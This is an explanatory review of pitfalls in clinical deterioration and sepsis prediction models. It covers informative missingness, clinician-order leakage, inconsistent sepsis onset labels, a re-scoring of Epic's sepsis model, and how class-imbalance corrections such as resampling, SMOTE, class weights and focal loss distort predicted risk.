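Even a measured value can reflect a decision. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, was a normal 500 ml but was associated with a high risk. Staff record tidal volume only for patients on a ventilator, who are generally sicker. Doctors also set the ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, more often in serious cases.

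### Three kinds of missing value

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing value by what determines whether a measurement is made. Let x be the lactate level a test would show, o everything else in the record, and m the mask, which is 1 if staff did the test.

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(m = 1) depends on neither x nor o | The laboratory drops a tube of blood |
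| Missing at random | P(m = 1) depends on o, but not on x once o is known | A ward tests lactate in every patient with a NEWS2 score of 5 or more, and in nobody else |
| Missing not at random | P(m = 1) depends on x even when o is known | A doctor orders the test because the patient's skin looks mottled, which nobody writes down |

In the last example, two patients may have identical recorded vital signs, but the one with mottled skin is more likely to have a high lactate and to be tested for it. Filling in missing lactates from the measured ones then gives values that are too high. Suppose 20 patients on a ward look ill and have a mean lactate of 4.0, while the other 80 look well and have a mean of 1.2. If doctors test only the first 20, the measured mean is 4.0, but the true mean for the ward is 1.76. A program that fills gaps with the measured mean would assign a dangerously high lactate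 to the 80 healthy patients. GRU-D has a milder form of this problem, because it uses an average taken only from patients whom somebody chose to test.

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) point out that every patient has a lactate level, but a lactate result exists only if somebody takes a sample. They prove that if the decision to test depends on the lactate level itself, the distribution of lactate among untested patients cannot be recovered from the data alone. Programmers often fill the empty cells with a code such as −1, so the column of lactate values also shows exactly which patients were tested.

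Values missing not at random partly help prediction, because the pattern of missing values carries information about the outcome. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) covers the prediction of bloodstream infections associated with central lines (catheters in large veins). Adding indicators of missingness generally gave better discrimination and calibration than the other methods of handling missing values, and took the least time.

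### Timing against results

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how much a model can learn from the timing of laboratory tests alone. Using the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, they predicted who would still be alive three years later. For each type of test, they picked one test per patient at random, along with the previous test of the same type if there was one. They compared two models that both included age, sex and race. One added the two results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. The other added the hour and weekday of each test and the interval between them.

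The timing of tests predicted survival better than their results did for 118 of the 174 types of test (68%) where either was predictive. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who seem well, so the time of a test can reflect how ill a patient seemed. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m.

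Simply having a test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 types of test. Patients who had the test were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 types they were more likely to. These included cholesterol tests, which the hospitals studied typically order at routine check-ups. A model therefore cannot treat every extra test as a sign of higher risk.

These findings do not mean that timing matters more than physiology for an early warning model. Much of timing's advantage came from the interval between two tests. When Agniel and colleagues used a single test per patient, the best single predictor was the result or its flag for 126 types of test, and the hour or weekday for 118. Test results also predicted better than timing for lactate, troponin and oxygen saturation, which are more relevant to a patient in immediate danger than most of the 272 types of test. The cohort also mixed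 outpatients with inpatients, so a test at 4 a.m. was partly just a sign that the patient was in hospital. Separating the two groups explained some, but not all, of the association with the hour.

*DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022) studied a task closer to early warning, predicting death in hospital from 17 laboratory tests done in the first 24 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III. It used the C-index, which extends AUROC to the time until an event. For deaths within the next day, an LSTM that received only the filled-in results scored 0.853. Adding the mask and the time since the last measurement raised this to 0.873. For deaths within 14 days, both versions scored 0.697. The extra information seems to reflect concern about the patient's immediate condition, which an early warning model also has to predict.

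Better prediction does not always make an alert more useful. If a patient's predicted risk rises at 09:05 because a doctor has just ordered a lactate test, an alert gives that doctor no new information. It may still help if one person is worried and a different person can act. The CONCERN warning system, for example, uses patterns in nurses' documentation. A hospital might also want to rank patients already under investigation, perhaps to allocate beds, and doctors' suspicions are legitimate evidence for that ranking.

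### When ordering habits change

The association between a test order and an adverse event depends on local practice. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example starts ordering a lactate test for every patient on admission, while its mix of patients stays the same. An order no longer helps distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but a model that relied on it would give all 10,000 patients a risk of 15%. It would predict 1,500 events, although only 200 would occur.

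Smaller changes can have a similar effect. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for routine checks as part of their performance evaluation. A tick that might previously have indicated concern would then show only that the nurse had complied.

Jeanselme and colleagues tested such a shift within one hospital, where staff order different numbers of tests at weekends. They trained one copy of each model on patients admitted at weekends and another on those admitted on weekdays, and tested both on weekday patients. When predicting death within a day, the weekend copy of the LSTM with the mask and time gaps scored 0.047 lower than the weekday copy. For a simple model that used the last results and the number of tests, the weekend copy scored 0.061 lower. When the model used only the last results, the two copies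 scored almost the same.

Their remedy, DeepJoint, trains the LSTM to predict the timing, type and results of the next tests as well as the risk of death. The version that also received the mask and time gaps had the same C-index as the ordinary LSTM with those inputs (0.873), and its two copies differed by only 0.007 on weekday patients. This is promising, but about 1.1% of weekday patients died within the day, so the test set contained only about 26 such deaths if it was a tenth of the group, as in the main experiment.

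Leaving out the timing does not reliably protect a model either. The LSTM without timing still changed by 0.016 on weekday patients and 0.060 on weekend patients. Staff choose which patients to test, so the test results also shift when staff change how they order tests.

Recent models tend to use more of this information. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) extends GRU-D with the number of past observations, the share of missing values and the frequency of measurement in recent windows. It also warns that these patterns need careful use because they mean different things in different kinds of data. Zheng raises a related concern that if a clinician skipped a test because they thought it unnecessary, pretraining a foundation model on raw records could build that judgement into every model later adapted from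 it.

An alert system can also change the test-ordering habits it learned from. If doctors order more tests after an alert, the new orders may raise the predicted risk further. Jeanselme and colleagues warn that this could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Label leakage and the definition of sepsis

The label leakage described so far comes from inputs that a live system would not yet have had, such as diagnosis codes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on inputs that are available in time but reflect what clinicians already suspect. A lactate order placed at 09:05 is in the record at 09:10, so a model may validly use it then. But the order exists only because a clinician already suspects the patient is deteriorating. Rebuilding the record exactly as it stood at each prediction time does not remove this problem.

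Sepsis labels are especially likely to depend on what clinicians chose to order, because the usual definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection as well as organ damage. Researchers cannot observe suspicion in old records, so they infer it from orders for cultures and antibiotics. They usually detect organ damage by a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. The culture order can therefore be both an input to the model and part of the label. If nobody suspects an infection in a patient who has sepsis, the patient gets no sepsis label, and a correct alert counts as false.

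Researchers also disagree about when sepsis begins:

- *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) takes the suspicion of infection or the organ dysfunction, whichever came first.
- *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), a dataset of trauma patients, takes the time of the culture order, provided that antibiotics and organ dysfunction occur within a few days of it.
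- A rule from the agency that runs Medicare, the American public insurance programme, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within 6 hours of each other, and takes whichever came later.

In a hypothetical case, a patient's organ function worsens at 06:00, and a fever and a fast pulse develop at 08:00. A doctor orders a culture at 10:00 and antibiotics at 11:00. If the organ dysfunction counts under all three rules, sepsis begins at 06:00 under the first rule, at 10:00 under the trauma rule and at 08:00 under the Medicare rule. Keoliya and colleagues use a horizon of 1.5 hours for sepsis, so a prediction made at 07:00 covers the period until 08:30. Its label is positive under the Medicare rule and negative under the trauma rule, while under the first rule sepsis has already begun.

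All these times may be too late to be useful. In a survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time defined by Sepsis-3. With a 6-hour horizon, the first positive label comes an average of one hour after these clinicians would have begun treatment. Clinicians reading a short case description may recognise sepsis sooner than a busy doctor on a ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

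### Record length as a cue

The length of a record can also reveal the label. Suppose a researcher cuts the records of patients with sepsis just before onset and keeps the other records until discharge. Sepsis often begins soon after admission, so short records would mostly belong to patients with sepsis. A model could perform well by using the length of the record, but that would not help on a ward, where every record is short at first.

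Keoliya and colleagues guard against this by sampling each patient's prediction time so that patients with and without the event have a similar distribution of hours since admission. They also remove patients whose event came too soon after admission for a useful forecast.

### Errors in values and outcomes

Some noise comes from mistakes in data entry. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* excludes patients whose records show an average of 6 litres or more of fluid per hour. Such a figure is more likely to be an error than a real treatment. Limits like this catch only extreme errors and would miss a pulse of 58 entered as 85.

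Even when a lab result is accurate, the recorded onset of an illness can be late. Yang and colleagues note that creatinine, the blood test that usually defines acute kidney injury, can rise hours or even days after the kidneys begin to filter less. Deaths can also be recorded incorrectly. The hospitals in Agniel and colleagues' study identified most deaths by matching patients' details to a government file, and wrong or missing details led to errors.

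Random errors in labels weaken the training signal and usually make a model's measured performance look worse. A systematic delay in the labels is harder to notice because it can make performance look better, by moving the positive labels towards a time when staff are already testing and treating the patient.

### Re-scoring the Epic sepsis model

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much this matters for the widely used sepsis model from Epic, a company that supplies many American hospitals with their record systems. The model is a form of logistic regression that updates its score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. An earlier external validation had found that it discriminated much less well than its developer reported.

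The researchers used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They took the highest score in each hospitalisation, first over the whole stay and then over shorter periods. Positive predictive value and sensitivity are for the hospital's own alert threshold.

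| Predictions included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its performance also depended on which order marked the cutoff. Using only predictions from before the blood culture reduced AUROC to 0.53, while using only those from before fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so the lower AUROC before cultures is consistent with the model picking up their suspicion.

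Suspicion explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut also leaves less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut from the sepsis criteria to the first order, this model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's additional drop of 0.06 is a better estimate of the effect of relying on orders than its full drop of 0.15, though still a rough one.

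The design may also have put the model at a disadvantage. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. The researchers appear to have kept the stays without sepsis at full length. If so, those patients had many more predictions, and therefore more chances of a high maximum score, which could explain how AUROC fell below 0.5. It does not explain why the model flagged only one in five patients with sepsis before anybody had acted, because sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis.

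According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes.

The company has since updated the model, and the new version seems to depend less on clinicians' actions. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 validation in which its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when counting predictions up to the onset of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only those up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. If no order came before onset, the researchers used onset as the cutoff, so the two analyses were the same for those patients. Even so, the drop is far smaller than the old model's 0.15.

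### Checks that expose each problem

A masks-only test shows how well a model could predict outcomes from staff behaviour alone. The researcher deletes every measured value, keeps the masks, counts and time gaps, and retrains the model. Yang and colleagues cite a similar study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity but came close to published results for models with the full record. A strong result warns that the full model may rely on staff behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores physiology, because sicker patients have both more tests and worse outcomes.

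A values-only test removes the masks, counts and gaps and keeps the measured values. In the DeepJoint experiments, this lowered the LSTM's C-index by 0.020 for deaths within a day. Removing every trace of timing is difficult, because a code of −1 shows that nobody took the measurement, and a value that stays exactly the same for ten hours was probably carried forward. A cleaner version uses only measurements that staff take from every patient. On a ward that follows NEWS2, it should also keep only one reading per fixed interval, because nurses observe sicker patients more often.

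The two tests together cannot divide a model's performance into a share due to biology and a share due to care. Shahin and colleagues prove that this division is impossible when the decision to order a measurement depends on the value itself. Comparing hospitals doesn't separate the two shares either. In their worked example, patients with the same model summary have outcome rates that differ by 9.6 percentage points between two hospitals, although the disease works identically at both. The rates differ because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients and the summary omits some relevant information.

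Cutting the record before the first order is the most direct test of whether a model can warn staff of something they don't yet know. The cut changes the prevalence and the amount of history, so a comparison model without orders, like the one at Michigan, is essential. Patients without the event also need a comparable cut, which can be checked with a model that receives only the time since admission. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, record length still predicts the label. Because some orders are routine screening and clinicians sometimes suspect a problem without placing an order, Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several signs of recognition, such as the first note that mentions an infection.

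To check the effect of label noise, researchers can score the same predictions against several definitions of onset and see whether the ranking of models changes. Yang and colleagues also propose a check for models meant to recognise deterioration before staff do. Clinicians review each record as it stood at a given hour, without knowing what happened next or what the model predicted, and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. This takes far more work than automatic labelling, but a sample of patients may be enough, and the label doesn't depend on whether anyone at the time thought to order a test.

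## Why rare events are hard to learn

Many models that predict "no event" for every patient have correctly estimated low risks, and the problem is how researchers converted those risks into yes-or-no answers. Researchers often blame class imbalance instead. Rare events make training harder, but mainly because there are few of them to learn from.

### Why most predicted risks should be low

Most of these models train by minimising log loss. If a model gives a patient a risk q, the loss is −log(q) if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not. Among patients whose true risk is p, given everything in their records, the average loss is

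L(q) = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

and its slope is

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q × (1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. This is true whether p is 50% or 0.1%, so imbalance alone does not push predicted risks below the true ones. For patients with a true risk of 2%, the average loss (using natural logarithms) is 0.098 if the model predicts 2%, 0.139 if it predicts 0.1% and 0.693 if it predicts 50%.

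Given enough data, a sufficiently flexible model's predictions therefore approach the true risks, most of which are low. Suppose the records in the cohort of 10,000 admissions allow a model to sort patients into three groups, and the model assigns each group its true risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.84, but no patient's predicted risk reaches 50%, so an alert threshold of 50% misses all 200 events. A threshold of 10% would flag 500 patients and find half of the events. The 50% threshold maximises accuracy, which is a poor goal when events are rare.

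In *DT-ICU*, Guo (2026) trained a network to predict death in MIMIC-IV. Without balancing of the training data, the network had an accuracy of 0.93 but a sensitivity and positive predictive value of zero. Guo describes this as a collapse into predicting only the majority class. The AUROC was 0.75, however, so the predicted risks still carried information about who would die, and the cut-off was part of the problem. When Guo balanced deaths and survivals in training, AUROC rose to 0.98, so the first network had also failed to learn much of what the records contained.

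Comparing models at a fixed threshold can make these two problems hard to tell apart. *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) compares MIMIC-III models trained with and without class weighting, which makes each death count for more during training. The weighted models missed fewer deaths at a threshold of 0.5, and generally at other thresholds too. But weighting raises predicted risks, so the models could miss fewer deaths even if they ranked patients in the same order. Comparing them at the same number of alerts would be fairer.

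### Few events, little information

The number of events limits how much a model can learn, however many patients there are. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves this for logistic regression. When events are rare and patients are independent,

variance of the estimated weights ≈ V / (number of events)

where V does not depend on the total number of patients. A hospital with 200 events in 100,000 admissions can therefore estimate the weights about as precisely as one with 200 events in 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many events. Wang's proof doesn't cover deep networks, but they have far more weights to estimate, so they presumably need more events.

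A flexible network can also memorise the events in its training data. If researchers train on 60% of the cohort, the training data will include about 120 patients with the event. The network may learn combinations of age, drugs and test times that identify only those patients, which lowers the training loss without improving predictions for new patients.

The events also differ from one another. In *Density-Aware Personalized Training for Risk Prediction in Imbalanced Medical Data*, Huo, Qian and colleagues (2022) point out that low-risk patients tend to be alike because they lack the common risk factors, while high-risk patients may have kidney failure, respiratory distress or something else. If the 120 training events had six different causes, the network would have an average of 20 examples of each.

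Copying the rare cases doesn't add information. *Rare Event Early Detection* copied sepsis cases at random until they equalled the other cases in number. Models without pretraining still strongly favoured one class, while models pretrained on other intensive care patients gave more balanced results. This suggests that the models needed more varied examples more than they needed an equal number of cases in each class.

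### What happens during training

Networks usually train on small random batches of patients. With 32 admissions per batch and a prevalence of 2%, 52% of batches contain no events and another 34% contain exactly one. When a batch contains only one event, what the network learns about the event from that batch can depend on the details of a single patient. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) shows that the rare class's gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) is noisier in small batches, so scaling the two classes' gradients to the same size is not enough unless the batches are large.

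Patients without the event also dominate the total gradient at first. With log loss, each patient changes the model's raw score in proportion to y − q, the label minus the predicted risk. If an untrained model predicts a risk of 50% for everybody, the 9,800 patients without the event push the scores down by a total of 4,900, and the 200 with it push them up by 100. Once the model predicts 2% for everybody, both totals are 196. The imbalance between the totals therefore disappears once the model has learned the prevalence, but learning which patients are at risk can take much longer.

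Francazi and colleagues derive a condition for a small training step to reduce the loss on the rare class as well as the common one:

1 + C × cos(α) > 0

Here C is the ratio of the common class's gradient size to the rare class's, and α is the angle between the two gradients. Early in training, C is roughly proportional to the class imbalance. If C is 49, the loss on the rare class rises whenever the gradients are more than about 91 degrees apart. In an experiment with 60 common cases for every rare one, the network classified all the common cases correctly within the first pass through the data, while its sensitivity to the rare class dropped to zero.

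This early drop matters less than the delay that follows, and some of it is harmless. Lowering everyone's predicted risk from 50% to the correct average of 2% raises the loss on each event from 0.69 to 3.91, but it improves the predictions overall.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra training networks needed to reach 90% accuracy in a rare group after reaching 90% overall. TabNet, a deep network for tables, needed 416% more training for high-income women, who made up 3% of a census dataset. In an image task where one class had 1% of its usual examples, a standard network needed 292% more. Larger networks generally needed less extra training. The data were not clinical, and accuracy was measured on the training examples, so some of the improvement in the rare groups may have been memorisation.

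Bachoc and colleagues warn that early stopping, which ends training when performance stops improving, tends to produce models that have learned only the majority. In the cohort, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.098 when the model learns that 2% of patients have the event, and then only to 0.075 when it learns the three risk groups. Learning who is at risk therefore accounts for only about 4% of the possible improvement. A validation set of 2,000 patients would contain about 40 events, so random variation could easily hide this gain. Training for longer gives the network a chance to learn the risk groups, but also more time to memorise individual patients.

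### Patients and prediction times

Imbalance is usually much worse when a model makes repeated predictions. If an event can happen once per stay, and stays with and without the event are about equally long, then

share of positive prediction times ≈ share of patients with the event × horizon / length of stay

In the cohort, 2% of patients have the event and the average stay is 5 days, or 120 hours. With a 6-hour horizon, the share of prediction times that are positive is 2% × 6 / 120, or 0.1%. That is 999 negative prediction times for each positive one, compared with 49 patients without the event for each patient with it.

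Real datasets show the same pattern. In the MIMIC-III data that Huo and colleagues use, 7.57 patients survive for every one who dies, so about 11.7% die. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022) predict death within 24 hours throughout each MIMIC-III stay, and only 2.1% of their prediction times are positive. The two groups of patients are not identical, but most of the difference probably comes from counting prediction times rather than patients. According to *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (2024), 2,932 of the 40,336 patients in PhysioNet 2019 (7.3%) have sepsis. With hourly predictions, a 6-hour horizon and an average record of 40 hours, about 1.1% of prediction times would be positive.

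Repeated predictions also make the dataset look larger than it is. The 200 events in the cohort produce 1,200 positive labels, but the six from each patient come from nearly the same record. If m labels from one patient have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent labels. With ρ at 0.9, six labels are worth 1.09. Even the 144 positive labels that one circulatory failure can produce in HiRID would be worth only 1.11. Researchers also need to keep all of a patient's prediction times in the same part of the data, as *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* does. Otherwise, a model can memorise a patient in training and appear to predict that patient's event in the test.

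Learning is also difficult near the point where the label changes. In the earlier cardiac arrest example, the label jumps from 0 to 1 at 08:00, even if the patient's condition has not changed. Yèche and colleagues found high error rates around this boundary. When they replaced the jump with a label that rises gradually as the event approaches, their models missed up to 50% fewer events than with earlier training methods.

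### Rare events in sparse records

Informative sampling makes imbalance worse for some patients than for others. In the earlier lactate example, tested patients without the event outnumber those with it by less than six to one. Among untested patients, 50 have the event and 8,950 do not, a ratio of 179 to 1. An alert could help these 50 patients most, because nobody has yet acted on a suspicion. But the model has few examples of them, and their records contain less information.

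Record length can have a similar effect. When Guo balanced only the lengths of the training records, without changing the ratio of deaths to survivals, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.96 and sensitivity from 0 to 0.55. Much of the apparent class imbalance problem may therefore have come from uneven record lengths. However, the fully balanced model reached an AUROC of 0.98, well above the 0.89 that the same design reached with a fixed 72-hour record, so the model may have partly inferred the outcome from record length.

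Simulated data make it possible to vary class imbalance and missing measurements separately. In *Identification of robust deep neural network models of longitudinal clinical measurements*, Javidi, Mariam and colleagues (2022) tested nine deep models on simulated series of body mass index, glucose and blood pressure. When the two classes differed in the shape of their curves, the best model's AUROC fell from 0.91 with equal classes to 0.88 with one rare case for every four common ones. Deleting half the measurements lowered the best model's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.83, and a transformer's fell to 0.52, close to chance. When the classes differed in the level of the measurements, neither imbalance nor missing data had much effect.

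The simulation suggests that sparse records can harm prediction more than moderate class imbalance does, especially when the warning sign is a trend. But its imbalance was only 4 to 1, compared with 49 to 1 in the cohort. Javidi and colleagues also removed cases from the more common class until the classes were equal before training, so their result partly reflects the effect of having less data.

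### Varying imbalance in real hospital data

Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, varied the imbalance in two real datasets, eICU and MIMIC-IV-ED (about 425,000 emergency department stays). They dropped outcome classes that had fewer than a set minimum number of patients, so a lower minimum kept rarer classes and made the data more imbalanced. They used 15 settings for each of three emergency department tasks and 8 for each of four intensive care tasks, with ten runs per setting.

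The tasks included predicting the main diagnosis, length of stay, severity of illness, and whether the patient went home, moved elsewhere or died. The study compared single decision trees, random forests (averages of many trees), XGBoost, TabNet, and two networks pretrained on tables, TabPFN and TabICL. The researchers trained each of the first four without class weights and with three weighting schemes, and used the pretrained networks as they were, for 18 configurations in all.

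The main measure was macro F1. For each class, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is positive predictive value and recall is sensitivity. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Macro F1 generally fell as class imbalance rose. It fell most for individual diagnoses and less when the researchers grouped related diagnoses. TabPFN and TabICL ranked best in the emergency department data, while XGBoost ranked best in eICU. TabNet had the sharpest decline in both datasets and took the longest to train. Models without class weights often did as well as weighted ones, and sometimes better.

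TabNet's decline is consistent with Bachoc and colleagues' finding that the same network learns rare groups slowly. Brima and Atemkeng stopped training it after 15 passes without improvement on the validation data, which may have been too soon for the rarest classes. However, one network is not enough to judge deep learning, and the two pretrained models are also deep networks.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of class imbalance. Lowering the minimum class size makes the smallest classes smaller but also adds classes, and choosing among hundreds of diagnoses is harder than choosing among ten even when all are equally common. F1 also falls as prevalence falls, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, F1 for the event is 0.62 at a prevalence of 11.6% and 0.24 at 2%. A clearer test would keep the same events,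 vary only the number of patients without them, and measure discrimination as well as F1.

The results also provide little evidence about hourly warnings. In their preprint, *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, Brima and Atemkeng (2025) summarized each stay in one row of values, such as the mean and count of each vital sign in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They also dropped variables that were missing more than half their values, so the models received none of the rarely ordered tests that can distinguish the sickest patients.

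## Corrections for imbalance and what they do to predicted risk

An imbalance correction changes the training data or the loss so that the rare class counts for more. Researchers use these corrections widely, hoping the model will miss fewer events. Most corrections raise every patient's predicted risk by a large and predictable amount. They seldom improve the ranking of patients, and lowering the alert threshold usually gives the same gain in sensitivity without distorting the risks.

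### Resampling and SMOTE

Suppose researchers train on 6,000 of the 10,000 admissions in the cohort, 120 with the event and 5,880 without. Random undersampling keeps all 120 admissions with the event and a random 120 of the others. Random oversampling keeps all 6,000 admissions and repeatedly draws from the 120 with the event until there are 5,880 of them, so each appears about 49 times. Either way, half of the admissions in the training set have the event.

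Undersampling makes training fast, but it throws away 5,760 admissions. A simple case shows the cost. If a researcher compares mean lactate between patients with and without the event, and lactate varies equally in both groups, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

1 / (number with the event) + 1 / (number without it)

This sum is 0.0085 for the full training data and 0.0167 after undersampling, so the variance nearly doubles. Keeping five admissions without the event for each one with it would raise the variance by only 18%. Researchers who want a smaller dataset to save computing time don't need to undersample to equal numbers.

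Oversampling discards no data, but a flexible model trains on each event 49 times in every pass, which makes the 120 patients easier to memorise. A variant called double prioritized correction copies only the events from one group of patients.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new events instead of copying old ones. It takes a patient with the event, finds the most similar other patients with the event (usually five), picks one of them and computes

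new case = x(i) + u × (x(j) − x(i))

where x(i) and x(j) are the two patients' values and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the patients have lactates of 3.0 and 5.0 and u is 0.5, the synthetic patient has a lactate of 4.0.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that SMOTE can produce unrealistic patients even in an ordinary table, for example by interpolating between categories. Irregular time series are harder. Suppose one patient's systolic pressure falls from 120 to 80 in the third hour and recovers with treatment, and another's does the same in the eighth hour. The series halfway between them has two dips to 100 and never reaches 80, but it is still labelled as a patient who had the event.

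The two patients also had blood tests at different times, so a program has to put both records on a shared time grid before interpolating between them. Many of the values it mixes will therefore be filled in rather than measured. If staff measured lactate at 06:00 in only one of the patients, the mask for the synthetic patient is 0.5, which has no meaning. The synthetic pattern of tests also no longer reflects any clinician's judgement. Baj, Gandin and colleagues note that extending SMOTE to signals is not straightforward, and they used undersampling instead (*Comparison of discrimination and calibration performance of ECG-based machine learning models*, 2023).

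### How balancing shifts predicted risk

The effect of random resampling on predicted risk follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the prevalence and p the true risk of a patient with a given record. Then

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × LR

where LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common such a record is among patients with the event than among those without it. Random resampling ignores the records when it picks patients within each class, so LR stays the same. In a balanced training set, however, the prevalence is 50% and the first factor becomes 1. The risk q that the model learns therefore satisfies

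q / (1 − q) = LR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − π) / π

Balancing multiplies every patient's odds by (1 − π) / π. At a prevalence π of 2%, this factor is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of 2.58, which is a risk of 2.58 / 3.58, or 72%.

The same calculation for the three risk groups in the cohort gives these results:

| True risk | Risk after balancing | Patients | Events predicted after balancing | Events that occur |
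|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 8,000 | 1,581 | 40 |
| 4% | 67% | 1,500 | 1,007 | 60 |
| 20% | 92% | 500 | 462 | 100 |
| All patients | 30% on average | 10,000 | 3,050 | 200 |

The balanced model predicts 15 times too many events. The groups are still in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.84. With an alert threshold of 50%, the original model flags nobody, while the balanced model flags 2,000 patients and finds 160 of the 200 events. Lowering the threshold to 2% on the original risks would flag exactly the same patients without balancing. In general, a threshold of 50% after balancing is equivalent to a threshold of π before it.

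The shift is much larger for models that make hourly predictions. If 0.1% of prediction times are positive, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds by 999, and a true risk of 5% is predicted as 98%.

### Class weights and focal loss

Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the loss of each event by a number w. For patients with a true risk of p, the average loss becomes

−w × p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

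The expected weighted loss is lowest when q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p), where p is the true risk, q is the predicted risk and w is the weight on events. The weight therefore multiplies the odds by w. A weight of 49 shifts the predicted risks in the cohort as much as full balancing does. With a weight of 7, a true risk of 5% becomes a predicted risk of 27%.

Focal loss adds a second idea, which is to pay less attention to patients whom the model already predicts well:

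loss = −α × (1 − q)^γ × log(q) if the event happens

loss = −(1 − α) × q^γ × log(1 − q) if it does not

Here α sets the relative weight of the two classes and γ sets how strongly the loss discounts easy cases. A γ of 2 multiplies the loss for a patient without the event by 0.01 if the predicted risk is 10%, and by 0.49 if it is 70%. This reduces the influence of thousands of obviously low-risk patients on training.

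Ordinary log loss is lowest when the predicted risk equals the true risk, but focal loss generally is not. With γ at 2 and α at 0.5, which gives the classes equal weight, focal loss for patients with a true risk of 5% is lowest at a predicted risk of 25%. This prediction rises to 33% with α at 0.75 and falls to 18% with α at 0.25. For a true risk of 20%, with α at 0.5, it is 37%. Focal loss pulls risks towards 50% instead of multiplying all odds by the same factor. In theory it preserves the order of patients by risk, so any improvement in ranking has to come from the network learning better.

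### Recovering the true risk

A researcher who knows by what factor w the correction multiplied the odds can reverse it:

p = q / (q + w × (1 − q)), with w = (1 − π) / π after full balancing

For the patient shown as 72%, this gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 49 × 0.28), or 5%. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues analyse random resampling mathematically and propose a correction for models trained on balanced data. They tested it on logistic regression and tree-based models, using simulations and data from the International Stroke Trial. Calibration was very poor without the correction. Applying it generally improved calibration and did not change discrimination.

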